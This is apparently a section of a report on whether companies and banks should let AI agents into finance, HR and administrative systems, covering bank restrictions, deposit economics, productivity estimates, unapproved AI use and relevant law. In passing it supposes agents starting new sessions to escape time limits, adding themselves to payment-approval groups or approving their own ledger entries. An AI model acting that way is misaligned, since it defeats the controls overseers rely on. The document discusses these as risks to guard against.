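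Staff will hesitate to shut off an agent if the bank can't work without it. Suppose an agent that screens card transactions for fraud begins to behave strangely on a Friday. If nothing else can do the screening, the bank must either keep relying on a faulty agent or let transactions through unchecked. With a tested backup, the bank could instead use older, less effective software until Monday or have staff review only the largest transactions.

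Limits on working time and volume restrict the damage an agent can do before anyone notices a fault. For example, an agent that takes 30 seconds for each payment instruction can process at most 120 if the bank stops it after an hour. The limit would help less if the agent could start a new session by itself, or if the first payment were disastrous.

All the major US banks still use agents, including in payments and wealth management. In June 2025, PYMNTS reported that JPMorgan was deciding case by case how much access its agents should have. The tighter controls continue that approach but are stricter about passwords, logs and critical systems.

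Banks have more control over their own agents than over their customers' agents, but testing them before release isn't enough. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that deployed agents can behave in ways that "were not identified during testing and validation".

### The $47 billion calculation

Banks also have money at stake. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned in September that AI assistants could automatically move households' idle cash into accounts paying 3.3% to 5%, compared with about 0.1% in the average US checking account. A customer with $10,000 would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

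JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, equal to 16% of their liabilities. The Paypers reports that paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The calculation doesn't appear to be Sløk's own, as 财联社's *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026) ("Bank of America and Citi act to restrict AI agents") reports his warning but does not attribute the calculation to him.

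The arithmetic is sound apart from rounding:

$1.6 trillion × 0.03 = $48 billion

The $47 billion figure implies deposits of about $1.57 trillion, which rounds to $1.6 trillion. At the rates Sløk mentions, those deposits would cost about $52 billion to $78 billion.

But the calculation assumes the banks would have to pay interest on all of this money, which is unlikely. Customers need some cash for next week's bills, and some would keep their agents away from their savings. Paying 3% on a quarter of the money would cost the banks about $12 billion. Interest is also deductible, so at the 21% federal tax rate a cost of $47 billion would reduce after-tax profits by about $37 billion.

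Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, called talk of an AI-driven exodus of deposits "completely overdone". Pan reports that he told analysts customers can already go online and quickly move their money to a higher rate. They can, but most people don't check interest rates every morning, and an agent could. In The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*, Danny Lohrfink, a co-founder of Wealth.com, says this friction keeps money in cash that banks can lend at higher rates.

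### Security or deposits

The banks restricted agents on security grounds while telling regulators that agents might move idle deposits to earn more. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building its own sweep (a service that moves idle money automatically), called Smart Cash, and Schwab has its own assistant, Charley. A customer who can't use Muse to manage spare cash may settle for what the bank provides.

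Sending agents through approved read-only connections may also bring JPMorgan revenue that password logins would not. In November 2025, Akoya (2025) and Yodlee (2025), two companies that connect apps to bank data, announced new agreements with the bank that included pricing. The agreements came long before Muse, so they can't be a response to it.

Banks had the same argument with financial apps in 2019. Bloomberg News' *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* describes Cushion, a start-up whose chatbot logged in to customers' accounts and disputed bank fees. Cushion had won almost $1 million in refunds. A large bank threatened to block it and urged it to use an approved intermediary, but Cushion's founder feared that the intermediary would not let him contest fees. Using the intermediary would have protected customers' passwords, but it could also have protected the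 bank's fee income.

The dispute returned in 2025, when Schwab and Fidelity acted against platforms that let financial advisers access clients' retirement accounts through shared logins. The head of Pontera, one of the platforms, called Fidelity's action an "anticompetitive power grab", according to The Daily Upside's *Schwab Requires Customers to Update Login Credentials Shared with Third-Party Platforms*. Schwab said that sharing a login could void its guarantee to protect the client.

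This history supports both explanations. Banks objected to password sharing years before anyone could give Muse a password, so they didn't invent the security concern to protect deposits from AI. But they have repeatedly used that concern against companies that might take business from them.

Some of the evidence suggests that the banks restricted agents for security reasons. JPMorgan's restrictions cover bill payments, and letting an agent pay an electricity bill would do little to drain deposits, because the customer has to pay it anyway. People outside the banks share this concern. Lohrfink, who was frank about the commercial motive, also said there is "no undo button on a wire transfer" and that AI shouldn't execute financial decisions unsupervised. But Wells Fargo, whose chief executive dismisses the threat to deposits, is the bank that hasn't imposed an outright block. That is what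 we would expect if the motive were commercial, though one bank is too few to establish a pattern.

A better test would be an agent that identifies itself, uses a limited credential instead of a password, and waits for the customer to approve each transfer in the bank's app. Such an agent would avoid most of the stated objections to Muse, though the customer could still approve a mistake. If a bank let it pay bills but refused transfers to a competitor's savings account, security would be a poor explanation for the refusal. This arrangement is compatible with Bank of America's insistence on human approval. JPMorgan has given no date for letting agents act directly.

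For now, the security case is good enough to justify blocking agents that use passwords, whatever else the banks gain from blocking them. It doesn't justify permanently refusing every payment by an outside agent.

### The replies, and the regulators

David Sacks, whom CBS News describes as the White House AI czar, objected to treating customers' agents as intruders. He wrote that most of the activity in the Axios report was customers sharing credentials with agents, which might break a bank's terms but was "in no way" a cyberattack. He wants banks to support these agents and cited American Express, where Muse users can connect their accounts and later limit or revoke the access. But he accepted read-only access as an interim step and called full access with a user's credentials "a different risk category", so he disagrees with the banks mainly about what they should do next.

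Consumers want some of what the banks are blocking. PYMNTS's research arm found that 37% of the heaviest AI users now manage their money mainly with AI. It also found that people want agents to check with them before buying anything, which is close to Moynihan's condition. In July, before the banks' announcements, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Mother Jones that very few companies deploying AI know how to test it well, and that ordinary users' agents could end up breaching institutions such as banks.

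Bank executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about the growing use of agents for financial transactions, according to a person familiar with the discussions. The Fed declined to comment, but regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. Officials think the law may need to clarify how a customer authorises an autonomous system to make transactions, and who is liable when a transaction goes wrong.

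Another unfinished rule could give banks more reason to build an approved connection for agents. In 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required banks to share account data with companies their customers authorise, and barred them from charging for it. Banking groups sued, and a federal court in Kentucky stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule. The bureau sent a proposed revision for White House review in August 2026. Open questions include whether banks may charge and who counts as a customer's authorised representative. If the final rule allows fees and admits agents as representatives, a bank could earn money from agents that use its connection.

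## What exclusion costs in productivity and unapproved use

A company that keeps an agent out of a system loses only the productivity the agent would have added beyond what the company's permitted tools provide. For example, a firm that won't let agents post invoices on their own can still let them draft the entries. It loses the time its clerks spend checking drafts, which is much less than they would need to do everything by hand.

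### The invoice calculation

A hypothetical firm handles 2,000 invoices a month. A clerk spends six minutes on each, or 200 hours in all. If an agent drafts every entry and the clerk needs one minute to check and accept it, the work takes about 33 hours. If the firm then lets the agent post 80% of the invoices unreviewed, the clerk checks only 400, which takes about 7 hours. Drafting saves 167 hours a month and unreviewed posting saves a further 27, so a firm that allows drafting but forbids unreviewed posting gives up only the 27 hours.

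At $30 an hour, those 27 hours are worth about $800 a month. One extra fraudulent payment of $18,400 every 23 months would cancel the saving.

The one minute allowed for each draft does not include time for the clerk to type it into the ledger. If the agent has no credentials to write to the ledger and the clerk needs another minute to enter each draft, the work takes 67 hours. Letting the agent post entries after approval would save 33 of those hours, which is more than would then be saved by letting it post them autonomously.

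### Assumptions that reverse the result

Autonomy is worth much more when reviews are slow. The table shows the same firm with a four-minute review.

| Monthly staff time | 1-minute review | 4-minute review |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 200 hours | 200 hours |
| The clerk reviews every draft | 33 hours | 133 hours |
| The agent posts 80% unreviewed | 7 hours | 27 hours |
| Saved by drafting | 167 hours | 67 hours |
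| Saved by autonomy on top | 27 hours | 107 hours |

If a review takes *r* minutes, drafting saves 6 − *r* minutes per invoice, and autonomy saves an average of 0.8*r* minutes on top of that. The two savings are equal when *r* is 3 minutes 20 seconds. If reviews take longer, the extra saving from autonomy is larger than the saving from drafting.

Slow reviews are common in other kinds of work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a software company whose management wanted AI to double output, and concluded that human attention had become the bottleneck. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two figures from OpenAI's GDPval, a test on professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Once an expert reviewed GPT-5's output and redid what failed, the work was only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. At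 that rate, the invented firm would save 21 to 56 hours by drafting instead of 167. GPT-5 is more than a year old and the tasks weren't invoices, but the gap shows that leaving out review can greatly inflate a claimed saving.

Skipping slow reviews saves a lot of time, partly because it leaves errors uncorrected. Lijo therefore divides the time saved per task by the extra errors per task to find how long an error can take to correct before the saving is lost. Posting an invoice unreviewed saves the firm one minute. If this lets through one more error in every 200 invoices, skipping review is worthwhile only when an error takes less than 200 minutes to correct.

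A one-minute review may also be too short to catch much. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − *e*^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time to find one. If *κ* is five minutes, a one-minute review catches 18% of errors. The firm's 167 hours therefore depend on errors being easy to see, for instance because the software shows the invoice beside the entry and highlights any mismatch. Lijo has tested parts of the model on AI reviewers but not on people.

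The result also reverses when work is useful only if done immediately. If malware starts spreading from a laptop at two in the morning, a drafted recommendation to disconnect it is worth little by eight, whereas an invoice due in 30 days can wait overnight for a clerk. Nearly all the benefit in urgent cases comes from letting the agent act alone, unless the company pays someone to be on call. Exclusion therefore loses the most benefit on a few urgent tasks in the administrative console, where an agent can also do the most damage.

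### Measured gains in finance

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT studied accountants who used AI in their ordinary work. According to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*, they analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms and surveyed 277 accountants. A company that sells AI accounting software provided the transaction data. Its software suggests a classification for each transaction with a confidence score, and the accountant can overrule it, so the study mostly concerns AI that drafts work for accountants.

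Accountants who used the software closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also moved about 8.5% of their time from data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients, which CFO Brew (2025) reports as up to 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. This share is far smaller than the 83% saving at the invented firm, largely because data entry is only part of an accountant's job.

According to CFO Dive, the study also found that accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who didn't. But the firms had chosen to adopt AI, as Choi and Xie acknowledge in the registration of a planned experiment, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024). Well-run firms may both adopt new software earlier and close their books faster, so the software may not have caused the whole difference. The survey has a similar problem, since almost all the respondents already used the partner company's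 products, according to the economics blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025).

The accountants tended to follow the software's suggestions even for uncertain transactions. Stanford GSB adds that junior staff were more likely than senior staff to accept doubtful output at face value, and gained less from the software. Some of the time saved may therefore have come from checking less.

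### Measured gains in IT and HR

The strongest experiment on administrative consoles comes from Microsoft, which sells the product it tested. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) randomly assigned 162 identity administrators to work with or without an agent. The administrators had to merge overlapping access policies, find missing ones, plan a gradual rollout and bring new users under the right policies. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, so the experiment measured what the agent added to those resources.

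Administrators with the agent scored 48% higher than those without it and finished 43% faster with accuracy held equal. They had only read access to the console, and the agent only made suggestions. A company could therefore get similar gains without letting an agent change anyone's permissions.

The subjects were freelancers whom Microsoft had recruited online, and they worked in a simulated small organisation. Some of their work remained poor. The average score for finding missing policies rose from 0.15 to 0.46 out of 1, so an administrator who accepted the results without checking could have left the organisation with serious gaps.

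Other studies of IT work have weaker designs:

- *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) recorded 108 tickets at a security operations centre where analysts used an AI assistant. The three analysts who used it most appeared to save 30% to 50% of their time, but the comparison relied on their own estimates of how long tickets took by hand.
- *SiriusHelper* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions from users of Tencent's data platform. Over seven days it resolved 33.5% of queries without a support ticket. Tencent estimates that it cut ticket volume by about 20.8% after allowing for growth, but there was no control group.
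- *TickIt* (2025) reports that problems took 39% less time to fix when its software escalated the ticket than when a person did. The two groups of tickets may have differed in difficulty.

There is less evidence for HR than for finance or IT. The benefits consultancy WTW has reported saving tens of thousands of staff hours, but it did not measure this against a comparison group. The nearest controlled evidence is from customer service, where, as at an HR helpdesk, people ask about their own cases and may be upset.

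Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report a randomised experiment at Alibaba with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Some workers supervised an agent that handled standard queries, and they took over when it failed. The others answered every chat themselves. The agent shortened chats and had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem, but customers rated its chats much lower. Workers who took over could usually rescue a chat when the agent had hit a technical limit. They were less successful, and put in less effort, when the customer was already frustrated. An HR department could expect the same problem when an employee has already spent ten minutes trying to get an agent to correct their pay.

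The experiment took place in August 2024, so newer agents may do better. Fewer than 10% of chats were eligible for the agent. Workers who supervised it also gave more attention to their other chats. Across all chats, service became faster with no material change in quality.

Drafting had uneven effects at the same company. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), AI assistance cut response times by about 12% for the weakest fifth of workers but lengthened them by about 9% for the best fifth. Among Choi and Xie's accountants, however, the experienced ones gained most. A company therefore can't assume that drafts will speed up its whole department, and should time its own staff before estimating how much productivity it would lose through exclusion.

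### Adoption, trust and profit

Surveys of agent adoption give very different figures depending on the question. In a PwC survey that TechTarget cites, 79% of senior executives said their organisations were already adopting agents. McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between May and June 2026 and used a stricter test, whether their organisations were scaling agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

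Few companies are scaling agents in high-stakes functions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* cites McKinsey figures of 12% for IT, 7% for HR and 5% for strategy and corporate finance. In the PYMNTS survey, 47% of finance chiefs would give agents no access for treasury management. A company that keeps agents out of its ledger for now is therefore unlikely to be far behind its competitors in finance.

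Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, although 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. This doesn't show that agents are unprofitable, because the 37% covers all kinds of AI at companies of all sizes, while the 40% covers only agents at large companies. Both figures are also based on respondents' opinions rather than audited accounts.

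Saved hours also may not increase profit. If ten clerks at the invented firm each save about 17 hours a month, profit rises only if the firm pays for fewer hours or uses the freed time for something valuable. The firm also has to pay for the agent. About one in five of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

*How a structured workflow can rein in AI's rogue agents* (Bulycheva and Schmedders, 2026) argues that companies often get the best results from fixed workflows in which a model does only the ambiguous steps. An agent may make many paid calls to a model as it tries different approaches, whereas a workflow makes a predictable number. The paper gives examples but no measurements. If it is right about invoices, a company that excludes agents could keep most of the 167 hours by using a model to read each invoice and ordinary code to prepare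 the entry.

### How common unapproved use is

Exclusion has greater drawbacks if employees respond by using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Estimates of the share of employees who already use such tools range from about a fifth to more than four-fifths. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* (2026) reports the lowest estimate, from Lenovo, and TechTarget reports the highest, from the security company UpGuard.

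The table compares them with four other surveys, using details from HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI* (2026), Williams's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026), Raconteur's *Unapproved AI use shows adoption is outpacing governance* and MarketingProfs.

| Sponsor | Respondents | What the survey counted | Share |
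|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees of large organisations in 12 countries | Use of AI outside the IT department's control | Between a fifth and a third |
| TrustedTech | US and UK employees | Use of "shadow AI" | 65% of decision-makers, 31% of other staff |
| BlackFog | 2,000 US and UK employees | Use of tools the employer has not approved | 49% |
| Okta | Knowledge workers worldwide | Use of unapproved tools | 52% |
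| Cybernews | 1,003 employed US adults | Use of tools for work that the employer has not approved | 59% |
| UpGuard | Workers, including security staff | Use of unapproved tools at work | More than 80% |

Several of the sponsors sell products for managing or securing AI, so they benefit from high figures. Respondents may also have interpreted "unapproved" differently, since the word covers both tools that nobody has reviewed and tools that the employer has banned. In the Cybernews survey, 57% said their direct manager knew about their unapproved use and supported it. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) found that 59 of 65 respondents at one software organisation knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details.

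*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that in a 2025 global study of 48,000 people, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The 44% figure includes misuse of approved tools, such as pasting in prohibited data. Because so many people avoided revealing their AI use, some would probably hide unapproved use from a survey too.

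### Whether bans hold

The surveys don't establish that bans are futile. In TrustedTech's survey, nearly a third of employees said they would keep using AI tools even if their employer banned the tools and might discipline them for it. That is a large minority, but about two-thirds did not say they would defy a ban. People also don't always do what they say in surveys, and the risk of losing a job may weigh more heavily when it is real.

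Small interview studies have found that some employees get around bans. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), blind and low-vision software professionals described their use of generative AI at work. Some suspected "quite a bit of unauthorized use" at companies that had banned it entirely, and one participant with some supervisory duties had knowingly let it happen. The study can't show how common this is.

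An approved tool probably reduces unapproved use without ending it. Rowe's *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* reports that 63% of respondents to BlackFog's survey thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight when the company offered no approved option. But Journal of Accountancy reports that 52% of employees in the Cybernews survey had approved tools at work, while only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. In the 48,000-person study, 70% of employees who used AI relied on free public tools and 42% on tools from their employer, so some used both.

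None of these surveys compares similar companies that differ only in whether they ban AI or supply a tool. Companies that supply one may have staff who are keener to use AI, or may have bought it because unapproved use was already widespread. A large company could run a better test by giving an approved drafting tool to a random half of its offices and comparing how much traffic each half sends to other AI services. The test would miss use on personal phones in both halves.

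The invoice calculation suggests that a firm can remove most of the temptation to use unapproved tools by supplying a good drafting tool, while still keeping agents from acting alone. With no agent, the clerks could save up to 167 hours a month by finding a drafting tool themselves. Once the firm supplies good drafts, only 27 hours remain to be saved, and a private chatbot with no access to the ledger can't save those by posting entries.

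### What unapproved tools can reach

Most of the evidence is about people giving information to chatbots rather than agents entering finance or HR systems. Rowe reports that 27% of employees in BlackFog's survey had shared employee data, such as names, payroll or performance information, with unapproved tools, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data. Among users of unapproved tools in Okta's data, 45% had shared HR material and just over 20% had shared login credentials.

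Unapproved use weakens exclusion's protection of personal data more than its protection of payments, since a chatbot that receives a copied salary list can't change anyone's bank details. Shared credentials are the exception, because anyone who obtains them may be able to log in.

Rowe reports that 51% of respondents had connected AI tools to company systems without the IT department's approval. That is slightly more than the 49% who said they used unapproved tools, perhaps because some connected an approved tool without permission. The question covered any work system or app, so the figure doesn't show how many connected AI tools to a ledger or payroll platform.

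Nudge Security, a security company, collects data from its customers' systems rather than relying on self-reporting. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) reports that the median organisation with any agents had seven. Agents often ran on the credentials of the employee who built them. Nudge Security found at least one connection to Anthropic's products in 74% of organisations and to OpenAI's in 67%, most often through Google Workspace. These figures include approved connections, and Nudge Security's customers may not be typical.

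The connections mostly give AI tools access to email, files, code or messages. That is less alarming than access to payroll, but anyone with access to a mailbox can use the password reset links sent there to get into other systems. The connections also last until someone revokes them, often long after the employee has stopped using the tool. In 2025, attackers stole the access tokens that companies had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool, and used them to take data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce systems.

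One in five organisations in IBM's 2025 study of data breaches had a breach attributed to unapproved AI, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI*. Organisations with high levels of unapproved AI use paid an average of $670,000 more per breach. They may have had weaker security in general, so AI may not account for all of the difference.

Blocking software on office laptops would miss many of these agents because they run inside online services such as project trackers and automation tools. A company that wants to keep agents out of its payroll platform also has to review which outside applications the platform accepts and revoke the connections employees have already approved.

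## What the law already requires of finance and HR systems

No general law in the United States or the European Union forbids a company from connecting an AI agent to its ledger or HR platform, but laws on accounting, data protection and employment limit what the agent may do. Most of these limits apply to a particular kind of decision or record, so a company that keeps agents out of a whole system usually goes further than the law requires.

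### Financial reporting at US public companies

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to personally certify the accounts. Every year, management must also assess the company's internal control over financial reporting, the process that gives reasonable assurance that the published accounts are reliable. At larger listed companies, an outside auditor gives a separate opinion on this internal control.

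Under the SEC's definition, internal control over financial reporting covers keeping accurate records, ensuring that management authorises payments, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorised transactions large enough to affect the accounts. The definition doesn't require a person to make each entry. Companies already let software calculate depreciation and match invoices, and an agent can post entries too if the company can show that its controls would catch a serious error.

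Segregation of duties comes from the frameworks companies use to assess their controls, not from the Act. Under the usual framework, from a group of accounting bodies known as COSO, companies should separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, use another control. An agent that can both create and approve an entry breaks this rule, because the approval no longer adds a second judgment. Suppose the agent misreads a contract's start date and records $2 million of revenue a quarter early. A manager reviewing the entry might open the contract and notice the error, but the agent would probably approve the entry based on the same misreading. The ledger would still show that both steps had taken place.

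Under US auditing standards, the seriousness of a weakness in a company's financial controls depends on whether a misstatement could get through and how large it could be, so a year without one wouldn't satisfy an auditor. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss an error big enough to matter to investors, the company has a material weakness. Management must then disclose it and can't describe the controls as effective.

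The company could fix this without excluding the agent. For example, its financial controller could review every agent entry above $50,000 before the books close. But a hundred unreviewed entries of $49,000 would still add up to $4.9 million, so the company would also need to check their total. Private companies generally have no such duty, although a lender or owner may ask for similar controls.

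### An audit finding about unused permissions

Permissions that nobody has misused can also be a problem in an audit. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that run identity checks on new customers, known as Know Your Customer checks, for a US consumer credit product. One agent coordinates several others, which verify identity documents, fetch credit bureau data and work out which further checks the lender's policies require.

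The old process, a mix of staff and fixed rules, handled about 100 cases a day and usually took two to three days per case. The agents resolved about four in five cases on the same day and passed the rest to people, who took up to a week. The difficult cases may therefore have become slower. Guda and colleagues give no error rate for either process.

At first, the agents ran on service accounts with far more permissions than an identity check needs. An access review found permissions that no job role justified. No agent had abused them, but they still counted as a control failure. Guda and colleagues conclude that a regulated company has to show both that an agent did not exceed its task and that it could not have.

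The lender's logs were also inadequate at first. US credit law requires a lender to give a refused applicant specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The agents' tools kept logs, but nobody could reliably link an entry to an applicant. Engineers had to change every tool to record a case number. Internal auditors could then reconstruct the steps behind any decision.

An approval gate caused another failure. The compliance team dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score, but the agents could not use the new policy until a person approved it. In the meantime, they kept running the extra check on applicants who no longer needed it. Internal auditors found the error, which the lender's monitoring had missed. Guda and colleagues suggest sending affected cases to a person whenever a new policy is awaiting approval.

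The lender is unnamed and its records are confidential, so outsiders can't verify this account. Guda and colleagues also prove mathematically that a program can determine from a case's log whether the agents met five conditions, such as using only permitted tools and a current policy. The proof assumes that every tool call passes through one control point and that the log is complete. They acknowledge that even then, the agents can meet all five conditions and still record the wrong decision about a customer.

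### What US bank supervisors expect

The main US guidance on models in banking doesn't cover AI agents. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in April 2026 to replace the previous guidance. *Model Risk Management* (OCC, 2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that the guidance is not enforceable and that a bank will not face criticism merely for departing from it.

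The exclusion doesn't exempt agents from other banking rules. KPMG (2026) notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if its poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The agency now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers, based on factors such as whether the bank can reverse an action and how much the system may do alone. A simple agent that can start transactions may pose more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may look most closely at uses such as payment agents and systems that release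 fraud holds.

The OCC's AI supervisory framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. According to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the controls for banks to consider include limits on permissions, human approval for consequential decisions, and records good enough to reconstruct significant actions.

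*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three supervisory agencies are also asking banks directly what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how they would shut an agent down. A bank may therefore let an agent make payments, but should expect to explain how it controls the agent.

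### Employment decisions in the European Union

The EU's AI Act classes some employment systems as high-risk, which gives their makers and users extra duties. These include systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates, monitor performance, or decide on promotion and dismissal. The classification depends on the system's purpose, so an agent that answers questions about parental leave would not normally be high-risk, even if it runs on the same HR platform as one that ranks applicants.

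The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never those that profile people. An agent that puts CVs into a standard layout might qualify, but one that scores the candidates would not.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Under Article 26, an employer that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
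- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk;
- keep its logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

The Act's oversight requirement doesn't oblige a person to approve every decision. An agent would be allowed to reject applicants overnight if its instructions permitted this and a trained recruiter could monitor and stop it.

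Guda and colleagues interpret Article 26 more strictly, arguing that an employer would breach it simply by giving an agent tools its instructions don't cover. That is a sensible rule for a company to adopt, but the Act refers to how an employer uses a system, and it's not obvious that an unused permission counts as use. Courts haven't been able to rule on this because the duty isn't yet in force.

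Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Dismissals and most rejections of job applicants are likely to qualify. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An employer relying on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision. Consent is hard to rely on at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

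A person who automatically accepts the agent's proposal may not satisfy Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agent's ranking of applicants if recruiters almost always follow it. An employer that wants to stay outside Article 22 therefore needs recruiters who read the applications and sometimes disagree with the agent.

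The AI Act also bans employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

### Discipline and dismissal in California

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that will bar employers from relying *solely* on an automated decision system for disciplinary or termination decisions from 1 July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files, work product or witness interviews. CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes the law more broadly, as banning employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

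National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of a system that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. If the reviewer finds from the employee's file that they were on protected leave, the employer can't use the system's output to discipline or dismiss them. The law also bars the employer from using the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it.

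The employee must receive a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. They can also ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The law contains no exception that lets an employer use the system for dismissals with the worker's consent, although GovBuddy's summary suggests it does.

The law doesn't define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so an employer might claim that its manager gave the agent's recommendation little weight. But once someone shows that the employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager who uses an agent's recommendation should therefore record what else they looked at.

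The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large employer, but state officials can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. Unions can waive the law in a collective agreement that meets certain conditions.

California's new workplace AI law doesn't cover an agent that rejects job applicants. A broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have applied to hiring and promotion and protected independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. The new law bans employers from using AI systems to infer an employee's protected status, such as religion, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

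### Administrative consoles

No general US or EU law appears to deal specifically with AI agents in administrative consoles. The rules that apply depend on the company's sector and on the data and systems the console controls. In the EU, for example, the GDPR requires companies in every sector to protect personal data with appropriate security, and financial firms must also limit access to their IT systems to what approved functions need.

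A US public company's internal controls over financial reporting extend to the consoles used to administer its finance system. Auditors test who can create accounts, change permissions and alter the software. If an agent can add itself to the group that approves payments, the company may have a serious weakness in its controls, even if the agent currently has no access to the ledger.

Industry standards add to these legal requirements. Companies that handle card payments agree by contract to follow PCI DSS, a security standard that limits the permissions of both user and software accounts. Many technology suppliers undergo a SOC 2 audit of their security controls because their customers demand it.

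Regulators are still working out how to examine these systems. The FDIC has asked for comments on how its IT examinations can distinguish unsafe use of new technology from properly controlled experiments, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*. California's law on dismissals excludes identity and access management tools, so it may not cover an agent that locks an employee's account after detecting suspicious behaviour, even though the lockout could feel much like a suspension to the employee.

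### Bans, human decisions and evidence

The table shows how these rules would apply to particular actions by an agent.

| Kind of rule | What the agent does | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Infers employees' emotions | The EU prohibits this at work, with medical and safety exceptions. California will restrict it from January 2027, with an exception for safety. |
| Ban | Infers an employee's religion or other protected status | California will prohibit this from July 2027. |
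| Human decision | Dismisses an employee | California will require a person's involvement from July 2027. The GDPR already does in most cases. |
| Human decision | Rejects a job applicant | The GDPR usually requires a person to make the decision. California's dismissal law doesn't apply. |
| Evidence of control | Creates and approves its own ledger entries | A US public company must be able to show that another control would catch a material error. |
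| Evidence of control | Releases payments at a US national bank | The bank should be able to show examiners how it limits, monitors and stops the agent. |
| Evidence of control | Creates administrator accounts | The company may have to show that it restricts and reviews this power, depending on its sector and data. |

The law mostly leaves organisations to decide whether to keep AI agents out of their finance systems. In HR, it limits agents' decisions about people more than their access. An employer could let an agent draft a dismissal letter or summarise a personnel file, as long as the employer protects the data, but generally couldn't let the agent decide who loses their job.

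Rules that require evidence give companies a reason to keep an agent's permissions narrow. To let an agent approve payments, a company has to design controls, test them and keep records for its auditors. If the agent can't approve payments, the company only has to show that the agent lacks the permission. This may lead companies to exclude agents from more of their systems than the law requires, especially when the agent's work there would be worth less than the cost of the audit.

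## Criteria for closing a system to agents and for reopening it

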